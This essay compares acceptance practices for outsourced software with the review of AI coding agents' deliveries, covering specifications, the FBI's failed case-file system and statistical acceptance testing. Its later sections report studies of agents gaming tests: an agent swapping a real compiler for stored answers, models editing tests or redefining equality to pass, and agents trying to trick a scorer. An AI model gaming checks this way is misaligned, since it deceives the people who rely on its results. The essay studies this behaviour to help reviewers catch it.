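# Quality assurance of outsourced software as a precedent for reviewing the work of coding agents

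## The comparison between outsourced code and agent code

In software outsourcing, a client pays an outside company or freelancer, the supplier, to write software, and must then accept or reject what the supplier delivers. Companies and governments have made that decision for decades, usually without having watched the work. To make it well, they have learned to write specifications, run acceptance tests, read samples of the code, pay a separate team to check it, and try suppliers out on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. People who supervise AI coding agents, systems that take a software task and return finished code, now face much the same decision, often many times a day.

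Offshoring, a term often used alongside outsourcing, means moving work to another country, whether or not the work leaves the organisation. A bank that hires a firm across the street is only outsourcing, and a bank that opens its own development office in Bangalore is only offshoring. According to *AI is the New Outsourcing* (2025), a blog post by an industry veteran, many companies set out to buy cheap work abroad and ended up building entire subsidiaries in places like India. The distinction matters because offshoring brings problems of distance and time zones, while outsourcing raises doubt about whether an outsider has done good work, as the use of agents does too.

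### The client's problem

Suppose an insurer orders a claims system from a firm in another country. Four months later it receives eight thousand lines of code and the supplier's assurance that every test passes. Nobody at the insurer watched the programmers write any of it. The insurer's engineers can run the program and read the code, but reading all of it carefully would use up much of the money that outsourcing was meant to save. So they decide whether to accept the code on partial evidence. Rejecting good code means a costly delay and probably a dispute with the supplier, while accepting bad code means that customers run into the faults later. In *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, the software developer Ayende Rahien reckons that mistaking code that looks right for code that is right could leave a client with six months of failures in live use.

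Engineers split the decision into verification and validation. Verification means checking that the software meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means checking that it serves its purpose. For example, the insurer's specification might require the system to close any claim after thirty days without a reply, even though many customers answer by post and need sixty. Code that follows this rule would pass verification but fail validation. More testing against the specification would not expose the fault, because the fault is in the specification.

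The client also cannot tell how skilled a supplier is before hiring it, or how much effort the supplier is making during the work. Economists treat both as parts of the principal–agent problem, which arises whenever someone (the principal) relies on another party (the agent) who knows more and wants something slightly different. Uncertainty about skill leads to adverse selection, in which clients who cannot tell strong suppliers from weak ones will pay only a middling price, and the strong ones, who can earn more elsewhere, drop out. Uncertainty about effort leads to moral hazard, in which a supplier that has won a fixed-price contract gains by putting junior staff on the job or skipping tests that the client will never ask to see. A remedy for one problem may do little for the other, as when a trial job shows a client something about a supplier's skill but less about how it behaves when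 unobserved.

Legal scholars and economists have already applied this framework to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines it with the common law of agency, the body of rules on people who act for others. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply it to autonomous systems in digital markets. For coding agents, the gap about skill remains largely the same. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, cite a benchmark of customer-service tasks on which a system that sometimes succeeds can be much less reliable when it has to succeed on every repeated attempt. One good delivery is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. The gap about effort is different for agents. An agent does not get bored or turn its attention to a better-paying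 customer, and its logs can give the client a view of the work that few outsourcing clients had. But an agent can still stop at code that merely passes the tests, and the client may not notice this from the finished code alone.

### What a coding agent returns

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits its edits for review before they join the main code. Programmers often call such a submission a pull request. In *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes how GitHub's Copilot agent opens a draft pull request, works on it in the background and then requests review. Osmani advises supervisors to require, with each change, a summary of the edits, the reasons for the approach, the files touched, the test results and any remaining risks.

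Such a packet is useful, but it is the agent's own description of its work. Zhu and Cai count a result as verifiable only if evidence from outside the model's narrative can confirm it. Code meets that standard fairly well, because the client can rerun the tests and check the diff, a line-by-line record of the edits, to see exactly what changed. They suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that navigates somebody's account by looking at the screen.

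*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, October 2026) describes how Google engineers let the company's model run unattended for 11 hours on Google's own open-source framework for building agents. The framework had roughly 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files, and nearly 17,000 unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of a program). The model had to find and fix slowdowns whose causes lay in a different file from their symptoms. After review, the engineers shipped two of its optimisations and rejected four. The two they shipped cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the package load 21% faster from a cold start. This is a single run that Google wrote up for the launch of its own product, so it doesn't establish a general acceptance rate. It still illustrates the client's position well,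 because the engineers had thousands of tests and still rejected more optimisations than they accepted.

Deliveries of this kind are now routine. Osmani reports that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, runs five sessions of it in a terminal and another five to ten in a browser. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI is automating some components of AI research and development, but that humans remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

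### Who draws the comparison, and who resists it

Rahien makes the boldest version of the comparison, arguing that nothing about the situation with agents is inherently new. According to Rahien, a client in the 2000s got good results from offshoring if it could specify clearly what it wanted and was good at checking that it had received it. Successful clients broke the work into reviewable pieces, defined acceptance criteria in advance, read the code that came back, and staged the delivery so that they could correct course before mistakes compounded. Rahien recommends the same discipline for agents, and finds the fashion for swarms of specialised agents baffling, since programmers already coordinate many contributors by dividing a system into modules with agreed interfaces.

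Writers in other fields draw similar conclusions. *AI is the New Outsourcing* lists communication, quality and context as the familiar difficulties of outsourced work, and concludes that companies should manage AI like any other outsourced function. In Lawyers Weekly's *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing*, an adviser on outsourcing deals says that the hardest part of such a deal is working out what the company requires, who makes decisions and what a good outcome looks like, never the contract, and that AI demands similar discipline. Commercial terms are also becoming more alike. PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* describes buyers who may pay an agent's vendor per refund resolved or per invoice reconciled.

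All of this evidence is testimony from experience, and some of it comes from people whose offshoring succeeded. Rahien remarks that nobody who survived offshoring tried to outsource a whole product in one go. That may well be true, but survivors are a poor sample for learning which precautions helped. A client that wrote careful specifications could have succeeded because it had picked a good supplier. A similarity between how companies pay for agents and how they paid for outsourcing is not evidence that the old quality checks will catch an agent's mistakes.

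Agents can also be compared to employees. Osmani thinks managing them is a lot like managing a distributed team across time zones, where the manager makes the work clear at the start, relies on written updates, and saves live discussion for decisions. *AI & Humans*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, similarly expects long-standing principles of human management to apply to teams that mix people with AI. Much of the practical advice is the same whether agents are compared to employees or to outsourced developers, but the person in charge can rely on different things. A manager sees staff at work, trains them and keeps them for years, while an outsourcing client mostly sees the delivered software and the bill.

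Ownership complicates both comparisons. The idea that a company owns its agents but does not control them appears to go back to a passage beginning on page 8 of *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. According to the passage, companies fully own and control their tools, which behave predictably once deployed. Workers have autonomy and may pursue their own goals, so companies manage them through contracts, incentives and oversight. An agent falls in between, because the organisation owns it like a tool but has to supervise it like a worker, since its outputs can be unpredictable. This is a milder claim than saying that companies do not control their agents. *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, MIT Sloan's summary of the report, omits ownership but keeps the advice to manage agents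 more like coworkers than like traditional tools.

Suppliers do not appear in that scheme, though they are arguably a closer match for coding agents than either of its categories. A client does not own its supplier or direct the supplier's staff from day to day, but governs the relationship through an agreement and checks on the delivered work. Many companies that use coding agents do not own them in any strong sense either, since they run another company's model on that company's terms.

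*AI Agents are not ready* challenges the comparison most directly. It tests AI agents against the American law of agency and finds that they fail, partly because they cannot fulfil a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. This objection weakens an approach like Kolt's more than the outsourcing comparison, because a software supplier usually owes its client what the contract demands and no general duty of loyalty. Clients built their checks for suppliers whose loyalty they could not assume. The paper's other main objection is harder to dismiss. Agency law presupposes two parties, but the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer of the application and the user all shape what an AI agent does. An outsourcing client that received bad code knew which supplier to contact, whereas a client whose agent delivers bad code may have caused part of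 the problem with its own instructions, and the rest may lie with companies that never saw the task.

### The argument in premises

With the rhetoric removed, the case for borrowing from outsourcing runs as follows.

1. Outsourcing clients had to accept or reject code that they had not watched anyone write, without knowing much about the supplier's skill or effort.
2. Certain practices helped them to decide better.
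3. Those practices helped because certain facts about human suppliers held.
4. The same facts hold for coding agents.

If all four claims are true, people who supervise agents have good reason to expect the same practices to help. Hardly anyone disputes the description of the client's problem. Whether the practices helped clients is a historical question. The answer differs for each practice, and finding it requires better evidence than veterans' memories. Most of the disagreement is about the facts on which the practices depended, which few clients had reason to write down. For example, clients drafting outsourcing contracts in 2005 did not consider whether their supplier might be replaced by a different one within days.

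A condition of transfer is a fact about human suppliers that a quality assurance practice relied on, and that must also be true of agents if the practice is to work for the same reason. Five of these conditions matter most.

- **Checking costs less than writing.** The client can afford to examine what it could not afford to produce.
- **The code was not shaped to the test.** A pass is evidence about the software's behaviour in cases that nobody tested.
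- **Different parties make different mistakes.** A second team has a fair chance of seeing what the first one missed.
- **The supplier on the job is the one that was tried.** Past performance is a guide to the present delivery.
- **The supplier loses from bad work.** Faults cost it money, future business or reputation.

Each condition can fail independently of the others, and if one does, only the practices that depend on it lose their support. Those practices might still work for agents for a different reason, but someone would have to supply that reason and test it.

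Several writers who favour the comparison have described changes that weaken one of the conditions it depends on. Rahien imagines work that once took six months taking six hours, which would leave specification and review as the expensive parts. Osmani agrees with the programmer Simon Willison that the natural bottleneck is now reviewing code, not generating it. Outsourcing lowered the price of code, but never so far that a careful review could cost more than the code itself.

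Zhu and Cai give a reason to doubt that the supplier doing the work is the same one the client tried out. In their account, the client tries out a configured system made up of a model, the surrounding software that gives it context and tools, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the surrounding software can alter the results even if the model stays the same. They also report that using several agents adds specialisation but introduces correlated failure. The agents tend to go wrong together, so a client is less able to rely on a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes.

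## Specifying the work

A programmer on the insurer's own staff learns many things that nobody has written down, such as that claims handlers don't show some reports to policyholders and that "closed" has a special meaning in the motor department. The person who can settle a disagreement about either works two floors up. An outside programmer has only the specification and whatever answers the client finds time to give. The specification therefore has to include what a colleague would already know, but the people who write it have trouble noticing what that is because it is obvious to them.

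An opinion piece from the technology publisher O'Reilly on specifications for coding agents describes how software teams used to cope with incomplete requirements. A senior engineer remembered half of the real requirements and explained them one meeting at a time, while reviewers and testers stumbled on cases that nobody had described. This was inefficient, but the work was slow enough for people to find the gaps. A coding agent, however, can turn a vague request into a plausible system before anyone has agreed on what the system should do.

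### From a sentence to testable statements

Suppose the specification for the claims system contains the line "users can see their documents". Two competent programmers could build quite different systems from it. A requirement is testable if someone who didn't write it could set up a situation, run the software and decide whether it passed. To turn that line into testable requirements, the insurer has to answer questions like the following, shown with answers it might choose.

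| Question | Testable statement |
|---|---|
| Are "their" documents the ones a person uploaded, or everything on the claim? | A signed-in policyholder's list contains every document on that person's claims, whoever uploaded it. |
| What about the handler's notes on suspected fraud? | A document that a claims handler has marked "internal" never appears in a policyholder's list. |
| Does "see" mean the title or the contents? | Selecting a document in the list opens its full contents. |
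| What if someone tries to open another person's document? | A policyholder who enters the web address of a document on someone else's claim gets a "not found" page. |
| What if a couple share a policy and then separate? | Once a handler removes a person from a joint policy, that person can open no document on it. |
| How soon must a new document appear? | A document appears in the list within one minute of its upload. |

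A tester with a few accounts and files could check all six. But the first two conflict if read strictly, because they require the list to both include and exclude an internal document on a policyholder's claim. Someone has to notice the conflict and add an exception.

Any claims handler could answer the question about fraud notes immediately. The question about separated couples is harder, because the insurer may never have decided the answer. A supplier who received only the original line would still have had to write code for that case, so a programmer would have set the insurer's policy by guessing.

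The list also has no natural end, because each answer brings in new terms that raise their own questions, such as who may mark a document as internal and who may remove the mark. Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, gives a further reason why no specification is ever complete. A client's needs change throughout a project, partly because the new software makes new things possible, although many textbooks assume that developers can capture those needs at the start and that they will then stay the same.

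### Omitted, ambiguous and changed requirements

People often use "bad requirements" to mean three different faults. An omitted requirement is something the client needed but nobody wrote down, like the rule for separated couples. An ambiguous requirement can be read two ways, as "their documents" can. A changed requirement was clear and correct when work began, but the client later wanted something else. For instance, the insurer might decide in the third month that brokers should see their customers' files too.

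Someone who knows the business can often find omissions by walking through real cases, and a second reader can often find ambiguities by restating the requirement in another form. Careful writing does little to prevent changes, so the client needs a dated record of its original request and a way to agree with the supplier on the price of any changes.

One fault in a requirement can also hide another. Easterbrook, who worked at NASA, describes requirements for the International Space Station's main communications bus, the shared line over which its computers exchange data. They specified how the bus controller should recover from transmission errors. One was a single English sentence with so many conditions joined by "and" and "or" that readers could hardly tell which combinations should trigger a reset. It also called for a pause whose exact length the engineers had not yet decided.

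A checking team redrew the conditions as a logic table, then used a software tool to look for combinations of failures that had no recovery action or more than one. It found a significant number with more than one and traced them to an omission. Nobody had written down that the software would work correctly only if it ran its checks in the order the requirements appeared in the document.

Easterbrook cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's result that a requirements error can cost 100 times as much to fix once the software is in use as during the requirements phase.

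### The Virtual Case File

The FBI's Virtual Case File is harder to assess because the client and the supplier disagreed about who was responsible for which faults. In June 2001 the bureau hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to put a web interface on its ageing case-management programs. After the September 11 attacks, it asked instead for an entirely new system, to be delivered within 22 months.

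For six months in 2002, FBI investigators and SAIC engineers met in two-week sessions to work out what the system should do. They produced more than 800 pages of requirements, according to the journalist Goldstein (2005), writing in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Matthew Patton, a security engineer who worked briefly for SAIC, told Goldstein that much of this concerned how the screens should look, down to the position and colour of buttons, when it should have described what the system had to do. Patton also said that programmers wrote their own small pieces with no idea how these fitted with the rest.

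The two sides agreed on a baseline in November 2002. Over the following year SAIC logged roughly 400 requests for changes. An SAIC vice president recalled that investigators would look at working code and respond, "That isn't what I meant." Some requests were only to move a button. Another was for a trail of links on every screen to show the user's path through the system. SAIC's eight teams had already built about a quarter of the software when that request arrived, and they had to go back and add the trail to finished screens.

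SAIC delivered the software in December 2003 and the FBI rejected it, listing 17 deficiencies. These included the lack of a way to search for people by specialty and job title, and a button labelled "State" that should have read "State/Province/Territory". SAIC replied that some were new requirements, and the dispute went to an arbitrator. The 17 deficiencies broke down into 59 issues and sub-issues. Goldstein reports that in March 2004 the arbitrator attributed 40 of them to errors by SAIC and 19 to changes in the FBI's requirements.

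So about two thirds of the disputed defects were the supplier's fault, in a project notorious for its bad requirements. The count is rough. It does not weigh issues by severity, and it has only two categories, so even an honest misreading of an ambiguous requirement counted as somebody's fault. It also covers only the FBI's first complaints. When the bureau's staff took sample investigations through the system from opening to closing, they found about 400 further deficiencies. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), the record of a hearing that February, the FBI's director describes problems that "cascaded" from 17 to 59 to 400, but the bureau's chief information officer explains that the 59 were the original 17 split into smaller parts.

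*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, lists eight causes of delay and extra cost, beginning with poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements. One project manager told the auditors that the scope of Trilogy, the wider programme, had grown by about 80%. SAIC also blamed shifting requirements, but admitted failing to enforce common coding standards across its teams. It offered to finish the system in another year for $56 million more. The FBI declined and abandoned the project in 2005, at a loss of about $104.5 million.

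The auditors advised the bureau to freeze the critical requirements before it signed another contract. SAIC had already tried something similar on a smaller project. In the second half of 2004, it built about a tenth of the original system to fixed requirements, with acceptance criteria agreed by both sides. It delivered on time and, by its own account, met every requirement. Yet an internal FBI assessment found that the software did not make most users more productive. They filled in and routed forms electronically, then had to print, sign and file them on paper. The project manager told Goldstein that productivity had never been the goal. In the terms of the previous section, the software passed verification but did poorly on validation. Freezing requirements makes a delivery easier to judge, but it also locks in anything the client has overlooked.

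The National Research Council reviewed the FBI's project in 2004 and, in a passage that SAIC quoted to the Senate Appropriations Committee, called it "essentially impossible" for even the most experienced developers to anticipate all the requirements in detail. It recommended prototypes and delivery in stages. The FBI eventually succeeded, after a decade of failures. The Niskanen Center's *How the FBI Blew 1 Billion on an Efficiency Project* credits new people with fresh approaches and in-house staff whom the bureau freed to work on the problem. In-house staff already know much of what a specification has to spell out for outsiders.

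### An experiment with explicit contracts

A clear specification is useful whatever the supplier's motives or track record, so this practice will probably transfer to agents more easily than some others. There is little controlled evidence, though. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) reports a pilot study in which coding agents received either an ordinary request or an explicit contract for the same small job.

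The ordinary requests resembled messages from a competent colleague. One was a report that a user could not sign up with an email address containing a plus sign, with a request to fix the bug without breaking the existing checks. The contract gave the same information under headings: the objective, what the agent should leave alone, which files and commands it could use, the expected tests, the evidence it had to return, and the acceptance criteria.

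The ten tasks, all in one toy program of about 600 lines, included fixing bugs, writing missing tests, tidying code and correcting documentation. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, did the work. Of the 64 runs, 60 formed 30 pairs that matched in task, model and repetition and differed only in the form of the instructions. The other four used a contract with a required report template.

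Automatic checks that the agents never saw then tested whether each change worked. When the task was to write tests, for example, the checking program inserted a defect and checked that the new tests failed. Separately, three AI reviewers scored every result without seeing the contract or the results of the hidden checks.

All 64 runs passed, and no agent touched a file outside its task, so the contract had no room to improve the code. It did improve the reports. The average score for sufficiency of evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, with gains in 22 of the 30 pairs and losses in none. The share of reports that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%, and the share that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%. No agent in the 60 paired runs included a section on remaining risks unprompted, but all four did when the template required one. This supports Osmani's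 advice to require such a packet with every change, because agents supply the evidence when asked and seldom otherwise.

The contracts increased running time by 38% and the use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, by 13%. The changes were also about 45% larger, mostly because of additional tests, and a few reviewers marked them down for doing more than the task required. The gain in evidence was somewhat larger for the weaker model. On one task, which involved merging duplicated code, the contract made matters slightly worse. It required the logic to exist "exactly once", which led reviewers into design questions that had not come up with the ordinary request.

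Schmalbach acknowledges that the tasks were too easy to show whether contracts prevent mistakes, since no run contained one. The reviewers, the agents, and the AI assistant that ran the study and drafted the paper all came from the same model family, so they may share a taste in reports. Nobody measured whether the fuller reports saved reviewing time. Demanding evidence from the agents and then scoring them on it is also somewhat circular.

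For a client deciding how much to specify, the pilot's design matters more than the points above. Both kinds of instruction contained the same information about the task, so the pilot tested the effect of structure and of demands for evidence. It did not test how much a client gains by writing down a requirement that would otherwise be missing, and missing requirements were the more expensive problem at the FBI.

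### How much to write

Some programmers now insist on a reviewed specification before any agent writes code, a practice known as specification-driven development. In the version that O'Reilly recommends, the client asks one agent to draft the smallest specification that another could safely build from. The draft should list assumptions, edge cases and open questions, and mark which claims a test can check and which need a person. A different agent then searches the draft for contradictions, missing failure cases and ways to satisfy the wording while defeating the intent, and a person judges the result.

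This is similar to the logic table for the Space Station but takes less effort. It should work best for ambiguities and contradictions, which can be found in the text itself. An agent that has no information about the insurer's practices could still flag the question of whether policyholders may read everything on a claim, but it could not answer it. Two similar agents may also overlook the same question.

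The argument for writing more is that it saves work on corrections. A one-line request is quick to write, but someone then has to read the result, explain what was wrong, and read the next version, only to find another gap. The argument against it is that long instructions can make an agent's work worse. O'Reilly's piece cites research by the company Chroma on "context rot", the tendency of models to become less reliable as their input grows, even on simple tasks. It adds that old plans, half-valid examples and out-of-date design documents pile up in a project until a model cannot tell a current requirement from a historical note. The piece has no measurements of its own, so it doesn't show how long a specification can get before it does harm. Schmalbach's contracts did not make the code worse, but the jobs were too small to test the effect of a long specification.

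The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of text. Each of the six statements about documents rules out behaviour that the insurer doesn't want, so cutting one isn't worth the space saved. A page on button colours, or a description of code that the agent can read for itself, adds length and rules out very little. O'Reilly suggests deleting the build plan once the code and tests exist, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety limits and obligations to outsiders.

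The right amount of detail also depends on the job. For a small task, a goal with a few examples, some exclusions and clear acceptance criteria is often enough. Routine data processing is worth specifying in more detail because it is easy to test. Exploratory work needs limits more than prescribed outcomes. When several agents pass work along a chain, each handover needs its own definition, since the next agent will treat the previous one's misreading as fact.

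### When rebuilding is cheap

Once SAIC had delivered the wrong system, fixing it would have taken another year. If an agent can do in hours what once took months, as Rahien imagines, a client can use the first delivery to find out what it wants. The investigators recognised their requirements only when they saw them, which badly delayed SAIC but would be a sensible way to work with such an agent. The insurer could order two versions of the documents page, one for each reading of "their", and show both to the claims handlers that afternoon. A change of mind in the third month would also matter less.

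However, rewriting code is only part of the cost that Boehm measured. Easterbrook explains that a requirements error may affect many parts of a program. An agent can rewrite all of them quickly, but someone then has to review them again, including the parts that were right before. The fault may also be hard to locate, according to O'Reilly's piece, because code that follows a flawed specification, like the insurer's thirty-day rule, can still pass every test. Unless the client corrects the specification first, the next version will probably have the same flaw. Small changes help because they are easier to diagnose and undo.

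Lower coding costs help least with mistakes that are discovered only when the software is in use. The FBI had planned to switch its whole staff to the new system over a single weekend, with no way back, which would have been reckless however little the code cost. Omissions are especially likely to go unnoticed until the software is in use, because a demonstration seldom includes a case that nobody thought of. Suppose the insurer learns of the gap in its rules for joint policies only after someone has read a former partner's medical report. An agent might correct the code within the hour, but that would not restore the former partner's privacy.

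## Acceptance testing

A specification gives the client a standard for judging a delivery. An acceptance test is a check, agreed as a condition of acceptance, that the client runs on the delivered software. A computer can run thousands of tests in minutes, whoever wrote the code, so clients can also use them on work from coding agents. However, a pass is informative only under certain conditions, and an agent can break one of them with less effort than a human supplier could.

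### The procedure

Before there is any software to test, the insurer and its supplier write down the situations that the claims system must handle, the correct result in each, and how many defects of each kind the insurer will tolerate. For the rule about internal documents, a test might sign in as a policyholder whose claim has three documents, one of them marked internal, and check that exactly two appear. Agreeing on the criteria early prevents the supplier from saying later that it never promised a function, and the insurer from inventing reasons to withhold payment.

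When the software arrives, the insurer's own staff install it and run the tests on a machine they control. They grade each failure by severity. A defect that lets a policyholder open a stranger's medical report is critical, while a misspelled label is minor. The contract might permit acceptance with ten minor defects but no critical ones. A count of defects without grades, such as the FBI's 17 deficiencies, is hard to interpret.

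The supplier then corrects the defects, and the client reruns all the tests, including those that passed, because a correction can break something elsewhere. Once the remaining defects are within the agreed limits, someone authorized to act for the client signs the acceptance.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose much the same arrangement for agents. Before any code exists, a person approves a list of what the software must demonstrate, and a person makes the final decision on releasing it. Tests the agent wrote for itself are never sufficient evidence.

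That last rule matters because developers also write tests, and agents write many. These tests help catch slips during the work, but they are based on the same reading of the specification as the code. If an agent wrongly takes "their documents" to mean the ones a person uploaded, its program will pass its test, and both will be wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the neglect of human users in research on coding agents, that tests the AI writes along with the code can leave the client with more to check, because someone must find out whether the tests capture the intent.

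A quick way to check an agent's tests is to run them on the original, unrepaired program, where they should fail, as Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) do in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A test that passes both before and after the repair doesn't show that the repair worked. Lu and colleagues also check their own tests by having the person who sets a task play a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. That person then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the tests wrongly reject it. A client could try both kinds of solution before relying on an acceptance test.

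### What a clean pass proves

Suppose the insurer runs 300 randomly chosen past claims through the new system and finds every result correct. If the system mishandles a fraction *p* of all claims, the chance of 300 correct results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for *p* = 1% and lower for any larger *p*. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%.

The general formula comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

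Demonstrating high reliability this way takes many tests. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n* for *n* tests, so showing the same rate requires about 47,000. Few clients could check that many results by hand. An insurer replacing an old system could run past claims through both systems and have a computer compare the answers, if it trusts the old system's answers.

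The rule also rests on assumptions that are easy to forget:

- The tests are independent random draws from real use. A tester who picks awkward cases will probably find more faults, but the formula no longer applies.
- Whoever or whatever judges the results does so correctly.
- The software and its use stay the same afterwards.
- The tests had no influence on the code.

Even when all of these hold, the rule gives every failure the same weight. If 1 claim in 5,000 involves a separated couple, a random sample of 300 claims has only about a 6% chance of including one, and the insurer may care more about a failure on that claim than about a hundred misprinted letters.

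Retesting after corrections slightly violates the last assumption. If 3 of the 300 claims fail, the supplier knows which ones to repair, and once it has repaired them the same 300 will pass. That second pass shows that the repairs worked, but the insurer has to draw a fresh sample to put a new bound on the failure rate.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If ten independently written versions of the system each fail on 1% of claims, any one of them has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Outsourcing clients seldom paid for the same system ten times, but someone using agents can order ten versions in a morning and keep whichever one passes.

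The rule fails if the supplier has the 300 claims and their correct results in advance and builds the program around them. A program that looks up each of those claims in a stored table is certain to pass, however it handles other claims. The chance of passing then no longer depends on *p*, so even 30,000 passes would put no limit on the failure rate.

### Visible and hidden tests

The usual defence is to hide some tests from whoever writes the code and leave the rest visible. The evaluation gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones, so a program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

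*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a specification and visible tests that each exercised one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query. The specification required these combinations, so the hidden tests added no requirements.

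The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several cheaper ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Nearly all came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Scores on the hidden tests were much lower, with average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps.

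| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Compiler that stored the answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |

The two compilers illustrate the weakness of the rule of three. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. The agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

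Deliberate tricks of that kind were rare. Most of the gap came from programs like the database, whose parts worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent satisfied the measure but not its purpose. That label seems too broad, because features are harder to build in combination, so an honest programmer of modest skill would have a gap too. In a follow-up experiment, they showed the agents some combined tests as well. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. If the agents had merely been aiming at the visible tests, better visible tests should have helped more consistently.

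For a client, a gap means that the visible score is misleading, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a design that leaves less room for innocent explanations. They took tasks from two established collections and altered the tests to contradict the written specification, for example by requiring 3 from a function that should return 2. They told the models to follow the specification, to leave the tests alone and, in the strictest instructions, to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An honest attempt would fail, so they counted every pass as cheating.

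Eight models from 2025 were tested: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, three Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. On realistic repairs to large projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short self-contained puzzles with one wrong value, it cheated in only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer for it, or redefined equality so that any comparison would succeed.

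These rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. Some passes are also less troubling than others. The Claude models passed mostly by editing tests, and a model that edits a mistaken test may have followed the specification even though it disobeyed the instruction about test files.

The comparisons between conditions are more useful to a client. On contradictory versions of the short puzzles, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but they made much less difference on the large projects. An explicit option to stop and flag the task for a person lowered the rate on those projects from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but did little for Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only prevented the models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced successful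 cheating to nearly zero but worsened results on the original, unaltered tasks.

Hiding tests from an agent can lower its performance, because tests contain useful information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents that handle a sequence of requests on one codebase, reports that scores for the newer models GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 rose by 4 to 5 points when the agents could see the tests from earlier requests. The agents could use the tests to detect when they had broken something and to learn the names and conventions that later work assumed. A sensible client would therefore show an agent some of the tests and hold back others.

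Other results for recent models are more encouraging than SpecBench's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every hidden test in all 15 runs of Sion and April's experiment, and the one gap in their earlier pilot came from a hidden test that required behavior the specification had left open. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, has agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original source, then compares the outputs on tests, some of them hidden. The best rebuilds of a 16,000-line bioinformatics program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. That figure combines visible and hidden tests, but with only one failure the gap can hardly be large unless very few tests were hidden. However, the original program may have been in the models' training data.

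These findings can be reconciled. Sion and April's services were small and precisely specified, and SpecBench's gaps were also smaller for short programs and strong models. MirrorCode's tests run the whole program, so an agent can't do well on them if the program's parts don't work together. A client can't infer from these results what the gap will be on its own work, but it can measure the gap by holding back some of its tests on every delivery. If the gap stays near zero over many similar deliveries, the client can place more trust in a pass on the visible tests.

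Once the client reports that the software failed a hidden test, the agent can tailor its code to that test, so the client needs a reserve of unused tests. The client must also prevent agents from interfering with hidden tests, as well as from seeing them. In an incident covered by METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents spent days trying to trick a scorer into accepting cheats, according to the investigation's co-author Greenblatt (2026).

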